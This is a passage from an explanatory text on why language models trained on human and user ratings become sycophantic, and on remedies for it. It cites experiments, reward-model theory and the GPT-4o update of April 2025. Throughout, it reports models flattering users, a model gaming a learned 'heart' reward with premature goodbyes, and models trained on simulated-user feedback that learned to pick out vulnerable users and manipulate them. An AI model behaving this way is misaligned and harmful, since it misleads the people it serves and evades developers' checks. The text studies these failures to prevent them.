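The experiments support the claim about incentives better than they answer the concern about burden. Language models and programs provided all the approval, so the experiments don't show that people can forecast well enough to train a capable agent. The language-model tasks also had only two steps. In a longer task, the developer has to decide how much work counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. Larger steps give the agent more room for tricks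 within a step, while smaller ones require more judgements and make it harder to see what each step contributes.

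## Flattery and training on users' ratings

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and the chatbot replies that she was right to walk out. She can read the whole reply, and she knows more about the quarrel than any other reviewer would. More time or a complete log would not change her judgement. She may still give the reply a thumbs-up mainly because it is pleasant to read.

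Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or good advice. Agreeing with a user who complains about her sister isn't sycophantic if the sister did behave badly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when it is inappropriate, meaning that it endorses a claim, a preference or a user's view of herself when the context calls for correction or qualification.

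The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer agreeable answers, reward models learn this preference, and training amplifies it. Each of these claims can be true without the next. A reward model may learn to score agreement highly but a good correction higher, and if a policy almost never flatters, training has little flattery to amplify.

### Do people prefer agreeable answers?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They also found that evaluators in existing preference data were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. People sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

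Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the same preference in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compared answers from different models. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four answers. A language model graded how far each answer sided with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

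| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People have a weak overall preference for agreeable answers, and ties in agreeableness were the most common result in every dataset. When two answers in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Much of this preference is reasonable, because agreeing with a valid factual claim is correct.

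The last row, which covers moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, is more worrying. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured validation of these claims by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred less validation. The gaps do not show that agreeableness caused the choices, since answers from different models differ in many other ways. But they suggest that a developer's choice of evaluators can determine whether the data reward flattery.

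### Advice about one's own quarrels

The best experimental evidence on users' preferences comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first found that 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, on average, 49% more often than people did.

One of the three datasets consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Another dataset consisted of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the action in 47% of replies, excluding the many that took no explicit position.

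The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or said they were in the wrong. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Change with the affirming reply | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
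|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Making amends meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, the 10% drop was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read an affirming reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

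Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model more, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether an answer was balanced may not reveal flattery either.

Each participant saw only one kind of reply, as a chatbot user normally does. Someone told she was right in a dispute with her sister does not see the reply that would have made her consider her sister's side. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which the researchers suggest may be why they made participants less willing to make amends.

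The experiments compare approval with disapproval, which probably produces larger effects than comparing approval with a neutral reply would. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o in the live chat to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. They did not include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. They measured participants' intentions right after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised. All the participants were in the United States.

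### What a reward model learns from these choices

People's preference for agreement produces a reward model that favours agreement only under certain conditions, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can train the reward model to favour either group.

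For a reward model of the Bradley–Terry kind, what matters is the average log-odds over these mixed pairs:

$$B = E\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}\right]$$

If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when $B$ is above zero. They can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. Suppose evaluators compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. Nine of the corrections are clumsy, and the agreeing answer beats each one 60% of the time. The tenth is tactful and clear, and the agreeing answer beats it only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of the comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.1, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average. Some very good corrections in the data can therefore outweigh a mild general preference for agreement.

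Shapira and colleagues tested what existing reward models had learned by adding a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user write that she thinks the answer is X but isn't sure. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

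Reward models therefore score agreement higher than correction often enough to matter, although they scored correction higher on most of the questions. Some of the failures may not be due to flattery, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer can't reliably reward it.

### When training amplifies flattery

Suppose a share $p$ of the starting policy's answers agree with the user's mistake. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is the price in the KL penalty. In the notation used here for the penalty, Shapira and colleagues' result is that the optimal policy agrees with the mistake in a share

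$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

of its answers. Training amplifies sycophancy exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$.

Even a weak preference for agreeable answers can be enough to train a policy to flatter users. If evaluators choose the agreeable answer 59% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a score about 0.36 higher than the alternative. The first row of the table shows how this difference affects a policy that starts out agreeing with 30% of users' mistakes.

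| Scores | Before training | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agreeing answer scores 0.36 higher | 30% | 38% | 64% |
| Corrections score 1; agreeing answers score 0, but one in 20 scores 3 | 30% | 24% | 98% |

In the second row, corrections score higher on average than flattery (1 against 0.15), and mild training makes the policy more honest. But with stronger training (lower $\beta$), the few highest scores dominate, and the policy flatters almost everyone. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would expect stronger training to make the policy more honest.

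The starting policy also matters. If it agreed with only one mistake in 1,000, the first row's preference would raise that to about four in 1,000 at $\beta = 0.25$. A model that is confident of the facts before this training is therefore much less likely to agree with mistakes afterward than one that is already unsure.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction with best-of-$n$ selection. Choosing from more candidates made the winning answer more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely where it favoured correction. A model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. Like Lang and colleagues' theorem, the formula describes an ideal case, so real training may depart from it.

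### Ratings from people who use the product

The evaluators in earlier RLHF studies were mostly paid workers who followed written guidelines. Developers of a deployed chatbot can also collect reactions from its users, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. They can train a reward model on these reactions, using the loss for single approvals, and add its score to those of the other reward models.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can give a message by holding a finger on it. They built a dataset of 1 million messages and trained a model to predict which ones had received hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so they raised the share in the training data to 10%. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and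 safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied the weight on hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Hearts are so rare that the 28% gain amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% gain is barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. The safety score also fell in both versions trained on hearts.

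Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model trained with the higher weight learned to say goodbye too early, and when a user typed gibberish, it said "bye" turn after turn. These goodbyes are an example of over-optimising a learned score, which the researchers could see only because "bye" is easy to count. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

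Their reward model's average score closely matched the change in hearts from real users, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

The replies also became more cheerful, and the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues did not report whether the cheerful versions agreed with more of their users' mistakes. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* suggests they might have. It compared original and warmer models on the same questions, with and without a user's mistaken belief in the prompt, to separate the errors caused by the belief from those the models would have made anyway.

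### How users differ from paid evaluators

Very few users react, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 90% of readers mildly like an honest reply, and one in 1,000 of them gives it a heart. Suppose also that a flattering reply delights only 10% of readers, but one in 50 of them gives it a heart. If 100,000 people read each reply, the flattering one gets 200 hearts and the honest one gets 90. Han and colleagues treated every message without a heart as a negative example, so their method treats a reader who was satisfied and moved on the same as one who disliked the reply.

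Users also rate responses straight away. The woman who quarrelled with her sister rates the advice before she has acted on it, and her thumbs-up stays in the data even if following the advice ends her relationship with her sister.

Finally, users rate responses to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues point out that evaluators may favour agreement because they share the prompt author's mistaken belief. This is bound to happen more often when the author is also the evaluator. The researchers therefore conjecture, but did not test, that training on users' ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent people.

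Bhattacharjee and colleagues' datasets give the conjecture only mixed support. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured validation of invalid moral and interpersonal claims far more than the paid workers in HH-RLHF did, as the conjecture would suggest. Across all claims, though, the paid workers favoured agreement slightly more than the voters did. The workers had been asked to imagine themselves as the users, which may have weakened the contrast.

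### Flattering only the people who reward it

A policy can respond differently to different users, so training may teach it to flatter only those who approve of flattery. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to flattery. They give a thumbs-up to 90% of flattering replies and 40% of honest ones, while everyone else approves of 50% of flattering replies and 80% of honest ones. A policy that is honest with everyone gets approval 79.2% of the time. A policy that flatters only the susceptible users gets 80.2%, so training favours it, provided something in the conversation reveals which users are susceptible. A developer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

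*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest. Further safety training and filtering by AI judges helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that this kind of training can reward manipulation, but not how often deployed chatbots manipulate people.

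Models can also adapt to a user without further training, because many chatbots now keep a profile of the user or a memory of past conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also increased such agreement, even when the personality was someone else's. A long, impersonal text slightly reduced it, so the extra length did not cause the increases.

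### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, between 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

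The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

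Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy either, even though OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage it and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

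OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' unease. It chose to rely on the numbers, and later called that decision wrong. The user trial was especially misleading because it measured success by the same kind of reaction that the model had been trained to earn, so a model that flatters people should do well on it.

By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

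That week, OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and instructions, and to let more people test models before release. It also planned to give users more control, for example by letting them choose between personalities.

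The second explanation, on 2 May, concentrated on how OpenAI approves releases. OpenAI said it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions
- offer an optional early test phase to users who want to give direct feedback
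- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations

The episode is good evidence that a developer's tests can miss sycophancy that users notice within days. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements that separate their effects.

### Slower and better-informed ratings

Asking users to rate advice after they have seen how it turned out could also help reduce flattery. The woman who quarrelled with her sister, for example, could rate the chatbot's advice a month later. But few people would answer so late, and those who did might blame the chatbot for things it could not have affected.

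Long-term use of the product is easier to record, and it might serve as a measure of the long-term satisfaction that OpenAI has promised to weigh. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active a week or two later, but they also warned that signals that come so much later are hard to connect to particular replies. A more serious problem is that flattery may itself bring people back, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said it would. Rewarding a chatbot when users return could therefore make it flatter them more.

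To get better-informed ratings, developers could instead try to broaden the user's one-sided view before she rates the advice. They could show her a second reply that considers her sister's side, or a critique of the first reply. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, but they found that people who knew a reply came from an AI system trusted it less and were swayed just as much. A general warning label would therefore probably not be enough.

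Developers can also have someone with no stake in the quarrel rate the responses, instead of the person involved. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, this should reduce the bias. But an outside rater knows only what the prompt contains, and if it gives one side of a quarrel, she may also side with the person who wrote it.

Replacing people with AI graders doesn't remove the problem, because the rules those graders follow can contain a bias of their own. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, which need not inherit evaluators' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges grade a small model using criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the criteria emphasised these values than when they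 played them down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

### A separate score for accuracy

A thumbs-up combines whether an answer was correct, useful and pleasant, so developers can score accuracy separately. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In the notation used above, the penalty is

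$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

When every agreeing answer scores 0.36 too high, the penalty is 0.36, which cancels the advantage. In the example where one agreeing answer in 20 scores 3, the penalty is 0 at $\beta = 1$ and about 1.25 at $\beta = 0.25$. Either way, the trained policy agrees with mistakes no more often than before training, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the policy that ordinary training would have produced.

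Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$ selection. To apply the penalty, a program has to detect when a user holds a false belief and the answer endorses it. People often imply their beliefs, and an answer can endorse one by leaving out an objection, so the detector will make errors that the model can learn to exploit. A penalty on all agreement would be easier to build, but it would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

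The method suits factual questions much better than quarrels, because a reference work can show that a date is wrong but not who should apologise. For personal advice, a developer could instead score whether the answer considers the other person's perspective or points out facts the user has not mentioned.

### Less weight on users' reactions

The simplest remedy is to limit the weight of user ratings. In Han and colleagues' experiment, a weight of 0.1 kept about a third of the gain in hearts and caused a quarter of the loss in helpfulness, and the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes.

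However, the right weight depends on the rest of the training. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o each looked harmless separately but caused trouble in combination. Developers therefore have to retest a weight that worked for one version of a model whenever another part of the training changes.

Han and colleagues suggest that future work set a firmer limit by rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.5. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on hearts, the honest answer wins by 0.58 to 0.54. If the weight on hearts rises to 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.64 to 0.62. A rule that rejects any answer below 0.75 for helpfulness would choose the honest one at either weight. But if the helpfulness score comes from evaluators who like agreement, flattering answers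 will pass.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend changing the data before training. Developers could check how strongly their data favour agreement when the user is right and when she is wrong, then give less weight to the comparisons that reward agreeing with her mistakes. This keeps the reward for justified agreement, whereas giving less weight to all user ratings would reduce it.

### Why keep users' ratings at all?

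Users know things that paid evaluators have to guess, such as whether they have an oven for the recipe they asked for, or whether a letter they wanted help with sounds like them. Han and colleagues argue that experts following predefined guidelines optimise for what researchers think people want, which may differ from what the product's users want. Some preferences, such as for a cheerful or a dry tone, are also entirely up to the user.

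User ratings are cheap to collect and cover situations that nobody thought to include in a test. OpenAI still considers them useful after the GPT-4o episode, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It relied partly on user feedback to recognise the problem once the model was in use.

This suggests treating approval and disapproval differently. A developer can use a thumbs-down to find conversations that need a closer look, without training the model to avoid whatever caused it. An independent evaluator can then decide whether the model made a mistake or told the user something true that she didn't want to hear. Approval needs the same scrutiny when a user asks about her own conduct, because that is when it is the weakest evidence that the advice was good.
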